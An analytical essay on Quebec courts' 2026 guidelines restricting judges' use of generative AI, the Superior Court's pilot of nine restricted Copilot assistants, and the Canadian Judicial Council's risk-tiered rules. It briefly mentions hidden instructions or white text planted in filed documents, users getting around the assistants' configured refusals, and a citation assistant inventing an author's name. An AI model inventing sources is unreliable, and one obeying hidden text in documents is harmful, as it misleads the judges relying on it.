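This reason is also temporary, as the chief judges accept by promising to revisit the text if secure systems arrive. The Superior Court of Québec, one of the four courts, had already started work on this. According to its *Evaluation Report* (2026), 22 volunteer judges took part in a controlled trial of AI agents between December 2025 and March 2026. In its framework for the trial, the court still insisted that AI must not replace judicial decision-making, even with a tool the court had chosen itself.

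### Public confidence

Richard Wagner, the Chief Justice of Canada, said in an October 2024 statement that the public trusts the courts because judges decide soundly, so judges must keep exclusive responsibility for their decisions (Canadian Judicial Council, 2024). In *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem*, the American appellate judge Scott Schlegel argues that the courts lose legitimacy as well as credibility if people start to believe that machines write judicial opinions. A judge's mistake also spreads further than a lawyer's, because a ruling can become a precedent.

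This argument can justify limits on uses that do not harm the reasoning. Sedley considered wholesale pasting unacceptable even when the text matched what the judge thought. But the argument depends on what the public believes, and the chief judges cite no survey. People may strongly object to a machine-written judgment, but they may also object to waiting a year for a human one. If public attitudes changed, this reason for the limits would weaken, regardless of the others.

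People who share a concern for legitimacy can support different rules. Schlegel accepts AI for editing, formatting and help with checking citations, provided that judges never rely on it alone or let it supply the reasoning. Quebec's chief judges have the same concern but exclude draft judgments from AI correction.

### Pressure from AI-written filings

Shortly before signing the guidelines, Chief Justice Paquette described the courts' practical worries in an interview published on 5 August (Mach, 2026, *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts*). Paquette said that better-written filings from people without lawyers benefit judges as well as litigants. But the filings are also longer, because producing another ten pages takes almost no effort.

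Paquette sees this directly when deciding, as chief justice, whether people the court has declared vexatious litigants (those who repeatedly bring meritless cases) may start a new case. Their applications have become noticeably longer and more sophisticated. Paquette said AI multiplies "by 10" the time these litigants can waste and the pressure they can put on the system.

Checking citations also takes more time. Paquette called a fabricated quotation more insidious than a weak argument because it looks legitimate. Steven Hinkley, a judge of the Alberta Court of Justice, told Mach that reading submissions used to be one job and is now two.

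Paquette acknowledged that these observations are "necessarily impressionistic", since the court cannot confirm which filings involved AI. Survey evidence is consistent with them. By June 2026, 51.4% of respondents to an intake survey by the National Self-Represented Litigants Project, a support organization, had reported using AI for their cases. Respondents had sought help, so the figure may not hold for all litigants. Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal warned in an October ruling that courts cannot give irrelevant AI filings an unlimited audience (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*).

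All of this concerns litigants' use of AI, so it supports limits on judges only indirectly. Paquette connects the two by arguing that a single ruling that relied on fabricated material would have a dramatic effect on public confidence. A judge who never uses a chatbot could still issue such a ruling. The copying that the Supreme Court tolerated in *Cojocaru* is riskier now, because a paragraph copied from a party's brief may contain an invented case.

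The extra work also gives judges a reason to want the software. Lee describes courts with too few judges and clerks and too many cases, and calls a technology that might cut four hours of drafting to forty minutes "tempting, to say the least". The figures are illustrative. Lee treats it as established that the judge in the La Presse story used AI, but CFJC Today reports only that people questioned whether the judge had. Lee's point about temptation holds either way. Temptation makes firm limits more valuable, because a tired judge with a backlog is badly placed to weigh each use afresh, but it also makes those limits harder to keep. Lee supports the guidelines but describes them as a professional restraint on a workload problem that governments are responsible for, because they failed to fund the courts.

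## The objection that judges are told only what not to do

Lee wants British Columbia's courts to publish a joint text like Quebec's. Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer, agrees with the limits on judges but thinks the chief judges wrote a bad document. He told Canadian Lawyer for its 15 September 2026 article, "I agree with the substance, but I'm very disappointed with the form."

Shniger researches legal design, which aims to make laws and policies usable by the people who need them. According to *Dmitry Shniger*, a profile on the SBA Lawyers website, he was an in-house lawyer, law teacher and litigator in Russia before he came to Canada. In his view, good guidance explains both how to use something and how not to use it. He calls the Quebec text a list of prohibitions and risks that leaves a judge either to abstain whenever the position is unclear or to conclude that no use of AI can comply.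 Vernier reported on 17 September that he would have preferred the courts to make training compulsory before a judge uses the software.

Vernier called this the first public criticism of the guidelines, but Lee had already complained on 7 September that they do not require judges to disclose their use of AI. Lee supports the rest of the guidelines.

### Checking the criticism against the text

Shniger's description of the text as a list of prohibitions and risks is literally wrong, because section 5.2 lists five kinds of use that a judge may consider, but it is a fair description of the balance. Sections 4 and 6 list fifteen things, with some overlap, that judges should not or must not do with AI. Even for the five acceptable uses, the French text says only that AI "pourrait être envisagée" (could be considered). The guidelines do give some instruction on how to use the software. Section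 5.3 tells judges which originals to check the output against, and Annex A tells them to form their own analysis first.

Section 5.3 of the guidelines rules out confidential data for every acceptable use, and section 6 also advises judges not to give a tool any information that a law or court order protects. Canadian Lawyer's article nevertheless states that the guidelines don't explicitly prohibit the use of confidential data, though it adds that Shniger expects them to have that effect.

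Shniger calls this restriction unworkable and argues that the chief judges admit it when they write that nearly all material relating to judges' decisions is confidential. But that passage, a comment in the optional Annex A, concerns only "données relatives au délibéré" (data relating to the judge's deliberations). A contract filed by one party does not reveal the judge's thinking, and the public can usually read it in the court file. The comment therefore does not cover the whole case file.

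The condition in section 5.3 excludes data that are confidential "ou identifiables" (or identifiable). The article discusses only confidentiality, but the second term would have helped Shniger more, because almost every page of a court file names someone, even though much of the file is public.

Shniger is right about documents from the parties. Section 6 requires a judge to check their content, origin and format before giving them to a tool, and Annex A adds plausibility and "reasonable vigilance", but neither explains how to do this. He goes too far when he later asks, "Take away notes, documents, and confidential information, and what remains?", because a judge may still use a document after checking it and removing the identifiable data.

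The article also overstates one of the limits Shniger accepts. It lists "drafting any part of their reasons" among the things judges should not use AI for, but the guidelines make an exception for the descriptive part.

Shniger also objects to the substance of the guidelines, saying that confining AI to descriptive summaries "ignores AI's strength, which is pointing out inconsistencies." But he accepts that judges should not use AI to weigh evidence or credibility, and a common way to attack a witness's credibility is to show that two of their statements conflict. His two positions are compatible only if AI can list the conflicts while the judge decides whether they matter.

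Suppose two sisters are fighting over their mother's will in the Superior Court. The notary who drew up the will testifies in the morning that he met the mother alone, and in the afternoon that the younger sister was in the room. If a tool puts the two answers side by side, with their page numbers, it has picked them out as a conflict from hundreds of other pairs. That selection is a judgment of sorts, even though the tool has not called the notary a liar. Annex A advises against asking a tool to evaluate consistency. *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (Vernier, 2026) reports that the Canadian Judicial Council is less strict and allows the task with independent verification.

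A judge could get part of the benefit by asking the tool to find every statement about who was in the room, and then comparing the statements personally. But this works only if the judge already suspects that the notary's account has changed. Software would help most with inconsistencies that nobody thought to look for, so Shniger's disagreement with the chief judges is partly about substance.

### Five tasks for one judge

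Shniger's stronger claim is that, together, the restrictions leave judges very little they can use generative AI for. The judge in the will dispute could test this claim on five ordinary tasks.

| Task | What allows it | What stands in the way | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polishing a speech | 5.2, first item: linguistic correction of the judge's own text | 5.3: no identifiable data | Yes, without names |
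| Translating a draft judgment | 5.2, first item: translation of the judge's own text | The end of the same item, and section 6: no draft judgments | No |
| Summarizing a witness's testimony | 5.2, fourth item: strictly descriptive summary | Section 6: no case notes or recordings; 5.3: no identifiable data | No for most oral testimony; possible for a written statement |
| Building a chronology for the pending case | 5.2, third item: chronology from facts the judge has identified | Section 6: no notes on an ongoing case; 5.3: no identifiable data | Mostly no |
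| Finding a passage in a published decision | 5.2, fifth item: search in a closed source | 5.3, read literally: no identifiable data | Probably yes |

Suppose a judge is writing a speech for a graduating law class and wants smoother sentences. Correcting grammar and rewording a clumsy paragraph are purely linguistic tasks, but asking for a better opening joke is not, because the tool would supply content. If the speech thanks the dean, section 5.3, read literally, requires the judge to remove the dean's name first, even though anyone can find it on the school's website. The judge must also make sure that the company behind the tool will not train on the text. These precautions take a few minutes, and the judge can still use the tool to edit the speech.

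The judge is writing the draft judgment in French, but one of the sisters reads only English, and the judge wants to see how the reasons sound in translation before releasing them. The guidelines exclude draft judgments whatever data they contain, so replacing the names with letters would not help. Switching from a chatbot to a translation program may not help either, because section 2 counts some of those programs as generative AI. The judge needs a human translator. The Council is more permissive on this point too, since it would allow a judge to translate preliminary reasons with AI and then verify the result.

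Section 5.2 expressly mentions summaries of testimony, but the judge has to give the tool something to summarize, and section 6 advises against giving it the judge's own notes or, for now, recordings.

It is less clear whether the chief judges' advice covers an official written transcript. The advice refers to "de tels contenus" (such content) in a sentence about transcription tools and recordings, which arguably doesn't include a finished transcript. Under the guidelines, a judge who is in doubt should abstain.

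The judge could make more use of generative AI if the notary had given a sworn written statement. After checking the file for hidden text and replacing the names with letters, the judge could ask the tool for a descriptive summary and compare it with the original line by line. Even then, someone who knows the family could probably recognize the case from the two sisters, the notary and the disputed will.

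Section 5.2 allows judges to use AI to build a chronology from facts "déjà identifiés par le juge" (already identified by the judge), so the judge must first decide which events belong in it. In a dispute over a will, these might be the mother's diagnosis, the first will, her stay in hospital and the second will. Once the judge writes them down, the list is a note on an ongoing case. Section 6 tells judges to keep such notes away from AI, so the guidelines exclude the most natural material for a task they permit.

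The judge could instead submit the filed documents that contain the dates, again without names, and ask the tool to put the events in order. That leaves little for AI to do, since a spreadsheet can sort a dozen dated events instantly, and the guidelines do not apply to spreadsheets without generative AI.

Suppose a judge remembers that a published 90-page judgment from another case discusses the mental capacity needed to make a will, and wants to find the passage. This is a search in a closed source, and the judge can check the answer by turning to the page. But published judgments usually name the parties, and section 5.3 makes no exception for public information. The chief judges probably did not mean that a judge must delete names from a document anyone can download, since this would protect nobody, but they did tell judges to abstain when in doubt.

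The wording of the search matters too. Asking the tool to "find every mention of capacity" reveals very little, but asking it to "find where the court explains what happens when the notary failed to check" reveals something about the judge's thinking in the pending case. Asking for "the most important passage" would leave a normative choice to the tool.

So the judge can get help with the speech and most likely with the published decision, neither of which involves the evidence in the pending case. Shniger told Canadian Lawyer that the guidelines are "confusing about anything except corrections and mechanical mistakes." That is slightly too harsh, because judges can still use AI to search public decisions and summarize some filed documents. But he is largely right about work on pending cases, where the main obstacles are the rule against case notes, which he mentions, and the rule against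 identifiable data.

How much work the second rule adds depends on the document. In a typed contract, a judge or an assistant can replace the names with search-and-replace. In a scan of handwritten letters, someone has to black them out by hand, and a commercial AI tool cannot do this without first receiving the names. For short documents, the preparation and checking will often take longer than reading the original.

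### What the courts could reply

The chief judges could answer that they did not intend to write a user manual. They state in the preamble that the guidelines do not encourage the adoption of AI ("n'encouragent pas son adoption"), and detailed tips for getting good results from a commercial chatbot would look like an endorsement of it. Canadian Lawyer's article opens with Shniger's view that the guidelines are meant to discourage judges from using AI at all. That is a stronger position than not encouraging its use, though a judge who reads "abstain when in doubt" three times might interpret the guidelines that way.

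The guidelines are also for the public. Lee argues that an accused person should be able to know what a judge may do with AI, and that if a judgment cites an invented case, there should be a published standard it failed to meet. Clear prohibitions are more useful for this than advice on how to phrase a request, because a litigant can hold a judge to a rule such as "must not be used".

This answers part of the objection well. But the preamble lists helping judges use generative AI appropriately as the first aim, ahead of informing the public, and the Cour supérieure du Québec's press release repeats that aim. The chief judges therefore accepted at least some of the standard Shniger applies to them.

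They could also point to Annex A, an eight-step grid for deciding whether to use AI, which Shniger ignores in describing a judge with only two options. A judge can work through the grid in a few minutes and learn that using AI is fine for the speech but not for the draft judgment. But the grid covers only whether to use AI. It contains no example of an acceptable request and no method for finding hidden instructions in a file. Its answers also don't always match the main text, because it leaves some things out and adds others.

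The courts' best argument for telling judges to abstain when unsure is that judges lack a secure tool. A judge who pastes a draft judgment into the wrong program may reveal the outcome of a case before the parties know it, and cannot take the text back. That is much worse than losing an hour by abstaining unnecessarily, so the advice makes sense even if it means judges miss some harmless uses.

The Superior Court of Quebec wrote more warmly about AI in the framework for its own trial, where it controlled the software. It presented AI as support for "administrative, linguistic, and documentary tasks" and spoke of fostering "reasoned use" of new technologies. Canadian Lawyer had also found, in an April 2026 survey, that this court and the Court of Appeal had some of the most developed AI policies in the country. Inexperience is therefore a weak explanation for the joint text's cautious form.

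But these arguments support only the restrictions, most of which Shniger accepts. The chief judges could keep all of them and add a page of worked examples, with a sample request for a descriptive summary, a way to expose hidden text, and a plain statement of whether a published judgment counts as identifiable data. The page would need updating, and some judges might treat an example as official approval. These drawbacks are manageable because the chief judges already promise to review the text.

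There is some evidence that readers need the help. Lee writes that the guidelines "permit polishing text a judge has already reasoned out", which sounds like permission to polish a draft judgment. The guidelines advise against that, as Lee's article notes a few paragraphs earlier. The Canadian Press and Vernier's article of 17 September also left the exception for drafts out of their lists of permitted uses. These were summaries for the public, and a judge would presumably read the original more carefully. But a lawyer and two news reports all obscured or omitted the same exception, so it is probably in the wrong place, at the end of a long item that begins by allowing judges to correct and translate their own texts.

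Shniger's preferred remedy, compulsory training, would address only part of the problem. A trained judge would know how to look for white text in a PDF and how to write a neutral request. But training would not make it easier to build a chronology, because the restrictions on case notes would still apply. It would change the result of the five tasks only if the courts relaxed the restrictions in return, and Shniger would then be asking to change the substance of the guidelines as well as their form.

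An authorized, secure tool would not settle the debate, although Vernier remarked that the absence of one puts the whole debate in perspective. In the Cour supérieure du Québec's text, the chief judges advise against submitting recordings in the absence of an evaluated tool, and they require judges to check a product's training settings in the absence of an institutional one. But they exclude draft judgments, case notes and identifiable data without any such condition. Even if the courts deployed a secure tool, the judge in the dispute over the will could not use it to translate the draft or sort the notes until the chief judges rewrote those clauses.

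## The case for giving judges court-run tools

Before it adopted the joint guidelines, the Superior Court tried giving some judges supervised AI tools. According to the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), a public summary of the trial, several judges were already using AI personally by 2024, "without institutional oversight". The court chose to provide supervised tools rather than let this practice spread.

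A chief judge cannot see what a colleague types into a laptop at home, and advice to abstain will mostly influence judges who are already careful. If the court supplies the software, it can choose the legal sources, switch off risky functions and find out where the text goes. The Comité d'action's *Répertoire d’initiatives liées à l’intelligence artificielle (l’IA) dans les tribunaux judiciaires*, a directory of AI projects in Canadian courts, also presents the trial as a suitable alternative to free tools not designed for judges.

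But the argument only works if judges who get the official tool stop using the others. If they still use ChatGPT for tasks the official tool doesn't allow, the court won't have removed the risk.

### Judges who already used AI

In December 2025, just as the trial began, the Superior Court of Québec asked 13 of the participating judges how often they had used AI. Four had used it regularly, five occasionally, three rarely and one never, according to the court's *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). In a separate survey of the six judges who were to get access later, four had some experience with AI. So at least 16 of the court's roughly 197 judges had used it in some form.

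That shows the habit existed, but not how common it was, because all these judges had volunteered for an AI trial and most of their colleagues had not. The published figures also don't distinguish judges who asked a chatbot about the law from those who asked about things unrelated to their work.

The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Beyond the Anecdotes* describes specific ways judges already use AI. It draws on a webinar from a series that the U.S. National Center for State Courts runs with the Thomson Reuters Institute. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to lawyers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

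The Superior Court of Quebec had also tried advice. It held a mandatory training session on the benefits and risks of AI in October 2024, and its September 2025 governance framework "strongly discouraged" the use of AI tools outside the trial. It is unknown whether this changed anyone's behaviour, because the survey did not establish when the judges had used AI.

### How the trial worked

Forty-two judges expressed interest. The court sorted them by area of law, region and comfort with technology, then drew 22 at random from those categories. The trial ran for 98 days, from 8 December 2025 to 16 March 2026.

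The Superior Court of Québec divided the judges into three groups. Group A had the tools throughout, Group B lost them before the end, and Group C received them late. The court based this design on the "stepped-wedge" trial used in health research, in which every group eventually gets the treatment but at different times, so those still waiting serve as a comparison. Taking the tools away from Group B departed from that model and was meant to show how much judges would miss them. The court had also planned a control group without access, but dropped it because the weekly meetings and individual follow-up left too little capacity to run one properly.

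At those meetings the judges heard about risks such as hallucination, watched demonstrations and compared what they had tried. They got much more help than a judge gets with a commercial chatbot. This makes the results harder to interpret, because the judges were rating the software and the support together.

The court built nine assistants in Microsoft Copilot Studio, a product for making specialized chatbots, and judges opened them in Microsoft Teams. Each had one job. The Civil Code assistant, for instance, had the full text of the code and instructions to reproduce the relevant articles word for word. The court turned off web browsing for all nine and blocked the setting that would let them answer from the model's general knowledge.

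It also configured them to decline five kinds of request:

- help with reaching a decision;
- draft judgments;
- interpretation of legal texts;
- summaries of long texts;
- legal opinions.

Millán reported at the launch that the tools would help with "draft judgments", but the framework does not allow them to generate any part of a draft judgment. The court accepts that a determined user may get around such instructions.

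The restriction to approved sources did not apply to most of the trial's sessions. The writing assistant and the translator, which accounted for 71% of all sessions, had no collection of sources. They relied on the general language model because a passage can't be reworded or translated by quoting legal sources.

The ban on long summaries seems inconsistent with the guidelines that the same chief justice signed on 31 August 2026. The guidelines allow strictly descriptive summaries, but only outside tools are now available for producing them. A Superior Court judge could therefore ask a commercial product for a summary that the court had configured its own assistants not to produce.

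### Why judges could not enter case files

In the framework, the Superior Court of Quebec announced that all data would be encrypted and "hosted exclusively in Canada". By April 2026, however, it had reported that it could not guarantee that all processing would take place in Canada, because cloud computing spreads work across many machines. A company can store a document in Canada and still send the text elsewhere for a few seconds while a language model processes it. Foreign authorities may be able to access the text once it is abroad.

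The court gives this as the reason for telling judges not to submit personal information, or confidential information about ongoing cases. It can't be the whole reason, because even when the court expected all data to stay in Canada, the framework prohibited judges from submitting such information unless they anonymized it first.

A judge hearing a dispute over a will could therefore ask for the Civil Code articles on wills made before a notary, or have a general passage translated, but could not paste in the notary's testimony with the names left in. The later guidelines impose much the same limit on commercial tools. The court's version mainly protected against mistakes, which is a real benefit but a smaller one than the phrase "a safe tool for judges" suggests. If a judge forgot to remove a name, the text went into an encrypted environment that had passed a security review instead of a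 personal chatbot account.

While trying out the assistants, judges had them transcribe scans of handwritten notes, and the court lists this use among the valuable discoveries of the weekly meetings. The court does not say what the notes were about. Judges take many of their handwritten notes at hearings, and if these notes came from live cases, it is hard to see how the judges followed the rule to keep confidential material out.

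### What the judges did with the assistants

The court counted 893 sessions, or about 41 per judge. It also tested each assistant with ten questions or texts of its own and scored the answers out of ten.

| Assistant | Job | Sessions | Change in use | Test score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing Assistant | Revise and reword texts | 479 | +565% | 9.3 |
| Translator | Translate between French and English | 154 | +267% | 9.8 |
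| Code of Civil Procedure | Find articles | 67 | +49% | 8.9 |
| Civil Code of Québec | Find articles | 54 | +116% | 9.0 |
| IT Technician | Solve computer problems | 40 | +25% | 8.6 |
| Blue Book 2.0 | Reproduce passages from the court's internal family law manual | 38 | +36% | 7.0 |
| Citation Agent | Correct the form of references | 33 | +74% | 8.8 |
| Criminal Code | Find articles | 17 | −15% | 7.8 |
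| Bankruptcy Act | Find articles | 11 | −45% | 9.0 |

The judges used the assistants mostly for language work. In the final survey, which 19 of the 22 judges answered, 17 had used them to revise or reword text and 12 had used them for translation. For legal research, the judges often preferred the CAIJ Companion, a research tool from a Quebec legal information centre. After two months, 71% of 17 respondents rated it as more reliable than the court's assistants.

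In the final survey, 16 of the 19 judges (84%) agreed that AI is compatible with judging if a clear governance framework is in place, and the other three were neutral. Twelve (63%) wanted the court to offer the tools to all its judges, and three more favoured gradually extending them to other volunteers. Sixteen also agreed that the assistants had helped them do certain tasks more efficiently.

The question about compatibility was easy to agree with because it assumed safeguards would be in place. A judge who thought the trial's rules inadequate could still agree, believing that better rules would make AI acceptable. Five of the 19 disagreed that the trial's rules were adequate. The court does not report whether those five wanted tighter or looser rules, though some participants complained that the settings were too restrictive.

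After two months, 13 of 17 judges reported moderate or significant time savings, but 65% felt that their workload had stayed about the same. Fourteen weeks may be too short for small time savings on individual tasks to lead to faster judgments, and the court did not measure how long judgments took.

### Hallucinations

The Superior Court of Québec documented fewer than ten hallucinations across all use and testing. It compared this number with the 893 sessions and called the problem marginal.

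The count of hallucinations is a minimum, because it includes only those that a judge noticed and reported or that the coordinating team found in a test. Conversations were private to each judge, and neither the court's administration nor the Ministry of Justice could read them. This was a sensible protection for judicial independence, but it also meant that nobody could check the sessions afterwards for errors the judges had missed.

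Measuring hallucinations as a share of all sessions also makes the tools look better, because more than half the sessions were with the writing assistant, which worked on text the judge had supplied and had fewer chances to invent a legal source. In the final survey, four of the 19 judges agreed that the assistants had sometimes sent them in a wrong or misleading direction. This category is broader than hallucination but closer to what a judge would worry about.

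In the known example, the citation assistant was asked to correct a reference to a journal article and made up a first name for the author. It did this even though the court had given it an approved guide, blocked its access to the web and limited it to correcting the form of references. A wrong first name would rarely hurt anyone, but a model can make up a missing case number in the same way.

The court required judges to verify everything, but four of the 19 disagreed that the answers needed significant verification before use. Perhaps they meant that checking was quick. Some participants worried about coming to rely on the tools too much and checking less.

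### How far the results can be trusted

The court acknowledges most of the trial's weaknesses. The participants were volunteers, only 19 answered the final survey, and there was no control group. Choosing the 22 participants at random made the group more varied, but they were all drawn from volunteers. If the 155 or so judges who did not volunteer are more sceptical, support for wider deployment across the whole court may be far below the trial's 63%.

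The test scores should also be read with caution. The court's own team wrote the questions, and the answers were graded against what each question's writer expected. The court warns that real questions are messier and that the tools may do worse on them. At least one average is also wrong. The court gives the citation assistant an average of 8.8, but the nine perfect scores and one zero it reports average 9.0.

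The Superior Court of Québec makes a more consequential slip in writing that "Every agent shows positive growth", which it takes as a sign of lasting adoption, not novelty. In its own table, use of the Criminal Code assistant fell by 15% and use of the Bankruptcy Act assistant fell by 45%. The court also credits the translator with the strongest growth, although the writing assistant grew twice as fast. The two declining assistants had only 28 sessions between them, so the overall rise is not in doubt, but the court's explanation for it is. The trial started just before the Christmas holidays, and Group C joined later, so use would probably have risen even if no individual judge had become keener.

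Only one of Group B's six members called the experience positive, compared with all seven in Group A and five of six in Group C. Half of Group B thought AI was compatible with judging, compared with all 13 judges in the other groups.

The court concludes that uninterrupted access matters more than an early start. This is plausible because people who lose a tool while they are learning it may well resent the trial. But with six people in a group, two or three sceptics could produce most of the difference, and the published account omits how the court assigned judges to groups.

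After Group B lost access to the assistants, only two of the six judges noticed a gap in tasks they used to do with them. The court suggests that the others had not yet come to depend on the assistants. It is also possible that the assistants were not very useful to these judges, or that the judges went back to ChatGPT. A return to ChatGPT would matter a great deal for the court's argument, but the court gives no figures on it and does not report whether judges in any group used commercial tools less while they had the official ones. It does list more powerful commercial tools among the risks, because they could draw judges away from the court's assistants.

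No judge reported that AI had influenced a decision, and 84% felt it had left their autonomy intact. These answers are reassuring about influence the judges would have noticed, but they are weak evidence against cognitive anchoring, which people are largely unaware of. The court did not compare judgments written with and without the tools, so the trial cannot show whether AI made decisions better or worse.

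The trial shows that a Canadian superior court can give sitting judges restricted AI tools for language work and searching statutes, and that most volunteers who keep access will like them. It is far from showing that the tools make unsupervised use less common.

### A ministry that runs the court's technology

The assistants ran in the Microsoft 365 environment of Quebec's Ministry of Justice, in a part reserved for judges. The Minister of Justice is also the province's Attorney General, who regularly appears before the Superior Court as a party. When a company challenges a Quebec statute, for example, the Attorney General defends the statute, and the judge might look up the law using software on the ministry's system.

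Even without tampering, whoever decides which documents an assistant can search, which subjects it declines and when to install an update affects what a judge reads. The Superior Court of Québec considered it essential to keep the Ministry's technical or administrative choices from shaping the assistants, "even indirectly".

In *Valente* (1985), the Supreme Court of Canada held that judicial independence requires courts to control the administrative matters that bear directly on judging, such as assigning judges to cases, but not all administration. Email probably falls outside those matters, and courts already depend on governments for their buildings. An AI assistant that selects legal provisions for a judge seems closer to the matters a court must control.

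In practice the separation was difficult because the court had no technical staff specialized in AI, which it called the project's main operational constraint. Guillaume Bourgeois, a lawyer in the chief justice's office, initiated and coordinated the trial. The Ministry had technical knowledge and helped with the platform and security, but the court felt unable to discuss openly with it or other outsiders how the assistants worked.

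The court's first recommendation is to hire its own experts, and it considers the rest of the programme hard to sustain without them. But the court does not control its budget or hiring, so the Ministry has to authorize and fund the position that would reduce the court's dependence on it.

Funding for court technology was already in dispute. On 10 September 2026, Henri Richard, the chief judge of the Court of Québec, told some 300 lawyers and judges that the budget for Lexius, the project to computerize the courts, had run out. Vernier (2026), in *Le juge en chef donne rendez-vous au 5 octobre*, puts the project's current funding at 195.1 million dollars, of which about 164.5 million had been used by spring, and its completion in 2029, four years late. The outgoing justice minister, Simon Jolin-Barrette, replied that the justice budget had doubled from one to two billion dollars. Lexius is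 not an AI project, but an AI specialist for the Superior Court would have to compete for money from the same ministry.

Canada's federal courts get their technology from the Courts Administration Service, which Parliament created to keep such services at arm's length from the government. According to the Comité d'action, the Service launched an assistant called Amicus for registry staff at the Federal Court of Appeal in January 2026. It also tested three commercial translation tools on 62 decisions before choosing one, and legal translators review every decision the software translates. These projects suggest that a body answering to the courts can run this kind of technology, though they avoid some of the hardest questions because they help staff with procedure and translation rather than helping judges work out cases.

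The court would still depend on Microsoft even if it hired experts. When the underlying model changed, from GPT-4.0 to GPT-4.1 according to the court, the assistants' behaviour changed enough that the team had to retest all nine and postpone the launch by several weeks. Bugs later interrupted some of them, and the court now regards maintenance as a permanent need. The model it offered judges was also ageing. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August 2025, so a judge with a personal subscription could have used a better model.

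### From April to September

In April 2026 the Superior Court of Québec concluded that AI was viable in judicial work under strict conditions, and recommended that it consider offering the tools to all judges who volunteered. It also planned to make the most-used assistants permanent. On 31 August Chief Justice Paquette signed the guidelines, in which the Superior Court and the other three courts stated that no institutional tool was available. Neither the guidelines nor the Superior Court's press release mentions its trial of the tools.

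The two positions can be reconciled. In the preamble, the chief judges refer to the absence of authorized, secure tools deployed in the environment "de chaque cour" (of each court). The trial covered 22 judges on one court for 14 weeks. The Court of Québec, the municipal courts and the Court of Appeal took no part in it, and guidelines common to all the courts had to suit judges who had never had an official assistant. The trial was also not a deployment, and it had ended in March.

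Still, the chief judges could have mentioned it. The favourable report most likely did not lead to a permanent tool by September because the court, as it had said itself, had no specialist to maintain the assistants and could not hire one without the Ministry. Public attention to a disputed judgment, which predated the trial, may also have encouraged caution. Neither explanation is official, and the chief judges do not appear to have given one.

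There is no public information on what happened to the nine assistants after 16 March. In June 2026, the Superior Court of Québec's *Publications* page listed the trial report, its summary and the governance framework, but no follow-up. On 17 September, Vernier reported that none of the four courts had yet deployed an authorized, secure tool. The Ministry does not seem to have announced whether it will fund the position the court asked for. The guidelines mention a possible companion list of tools in use or under evaluation, but it does not seem to have been published.

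If the court switched the assistants off when the trial ended, all 22 judges are now in Group B's position, with months of practice using AI but no official tool. By the court's own reasoning, some of them will then go back to commercial assistants.

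## The Canadian Judicial Council's alternative: sorting uses by risk

On 20 October 2026, seven weeks after Quebec's chief judges signed their text, the Canadian Judicial Council published a second edition of its AI guidelines. Vernier reports that the new edition replaces the 2024 one and applies to federally appointed judges, including those of Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal. Judges on those two courts now have two sets of advice, which differ on what they may do with a transcript, a draft judgment or a commercial chatbot.

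### From principles to tasks

The first edition of *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts*, which Felsky and Eltis (2024) prepared for the Council, began with the rule against delegating decisions and went on to awareness, education and caution. The Canadian Judicial Council (2024) called the guidelines "aspirational and advisory" when it released them that October. A judge deciding whether to put a draft through a translation program mostly had to work out the answer from general principles. In *CJC AI Guidelines for Canadian Courts Leave Room for Improvement*, Escott, a research fellow at the University of Victoria who had drafted similar guidelines before, considered the first edition a significant step but wanted more practical guidance.

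The Council has since changed its emphasis. In 2024 it wanted to raise awareness of the risks while encouraging judges to explore safe and appropriate uses. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that it now aims to encourage judges to use AI to support the administration of justice, as long as they respect judicial principles. Quebec's chief judges had expressly declined to encourage adoption.

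The main novelty of the second edition is that it sorts judges' uses of AI into three categories. Vernier lists these examples:

- **Permitted:** administrative and drafting help, organizing documents, chronologies of uncontested facts, summaries that the judge then verifies, and improving the form of a text the judge has written.
- **High-risk, and therefore limited:** finding inconsistencies in the evidence, identifying ranges of sentences or damages, and translating preliminary reasons. The judge must verify the results independently.
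- **Prohibited:** putting court documents into tools outside the court's control, settling questions of law or fact, assessing credibility, exercising discretion, and deciding guilt or sentence.

Mach describes the categories as appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. Although "inappropriate" sounds more like advice than "prohibited" would, the label probably matters less than the fact that the Council, which wrote the list, also handles complaints about federally appointed judges. A judge would be unwise to treat the last category as a mere suggestion.

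That category combines two concerns. The rule about outside tools addresses security, which a court can handle by supplying its own tool. The other prohibitions protect the judge's role and would apply even to a perfectly secure tool.

Quebec's guidelines have no similar middle category. Under them, a judge in doubt should abstain. The Council allows three tasks that many judges would have doubts about, on condition of extra checking.

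### What checking can catch

How well this works depends on what a judge can verify. Suppose a judge is sentencing a man for a series of break-ins and asks a tool what sentences other courts have imposed. The tool gives a range of two to four years and cites eight decisions. The judge can look up all eight to confirm that they exist and that the tool reported the sentences correctly. That would expose a hallucination, but it would not reveal that the tool had left out five decisions with sentences of under a year, because every citation would still be correct.

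The judge would have to search independently to find the missing decisions, and by then "two to four years" may already have anchored the judge's thinking. Annex A of the Quebec text addresses this risk by telling judges to do their own analysis first. But the chief judges would probably advise against the request altogether, since a sentencing range bears directly on the outcome and the answer could introduce decisions that neither side had a chance to debate.

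Searching for inconsistencies has the same weakness. If a tool flags twelve conflicts in a transcript, the judge can quickly check them and discard the false alarms, but has to read the whole transcript to find what the tool missed.

This makes AI more useful here for checking a judge's own reading than for saving time. A judge who has already read the evidence and noted the conflicts could use the tool to look for others, and would be no worse off if it missed some. A judge who ran the search first and read only the flagged passages would be relying on the tool to select which evidence to consider, even after checking every result.

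### The two texts, task by task

The comparison below draws on the Cour supérieure du Québec's text of the joint guidelines and on Vernier's account of the Council's second edition.

| Task | Quebec guidelines | Council's second edition | Stricter text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries | A judge may consider them if they are strictly descriptive, fully verified and free of confidential or identifiable data | Permitted, with verification afterwards | Quebec |
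| Chronologies | A judge may consider them for facts the judge has already identified | Permitted for uncontested facts | Depends on the fact |
| Inconsistencies in evidence | Annex A advises against asking a tool to evaluate consistency | High-risk: allowed with independent verification | Quebec |
| Translation of drafts | Advised against | High-risk: allowed with independent verification | Quebec |
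| Outside tools | Possible for checked documents without confidential or identifiable data, if the company cannot train on them | Prohibited for court documents | Council |

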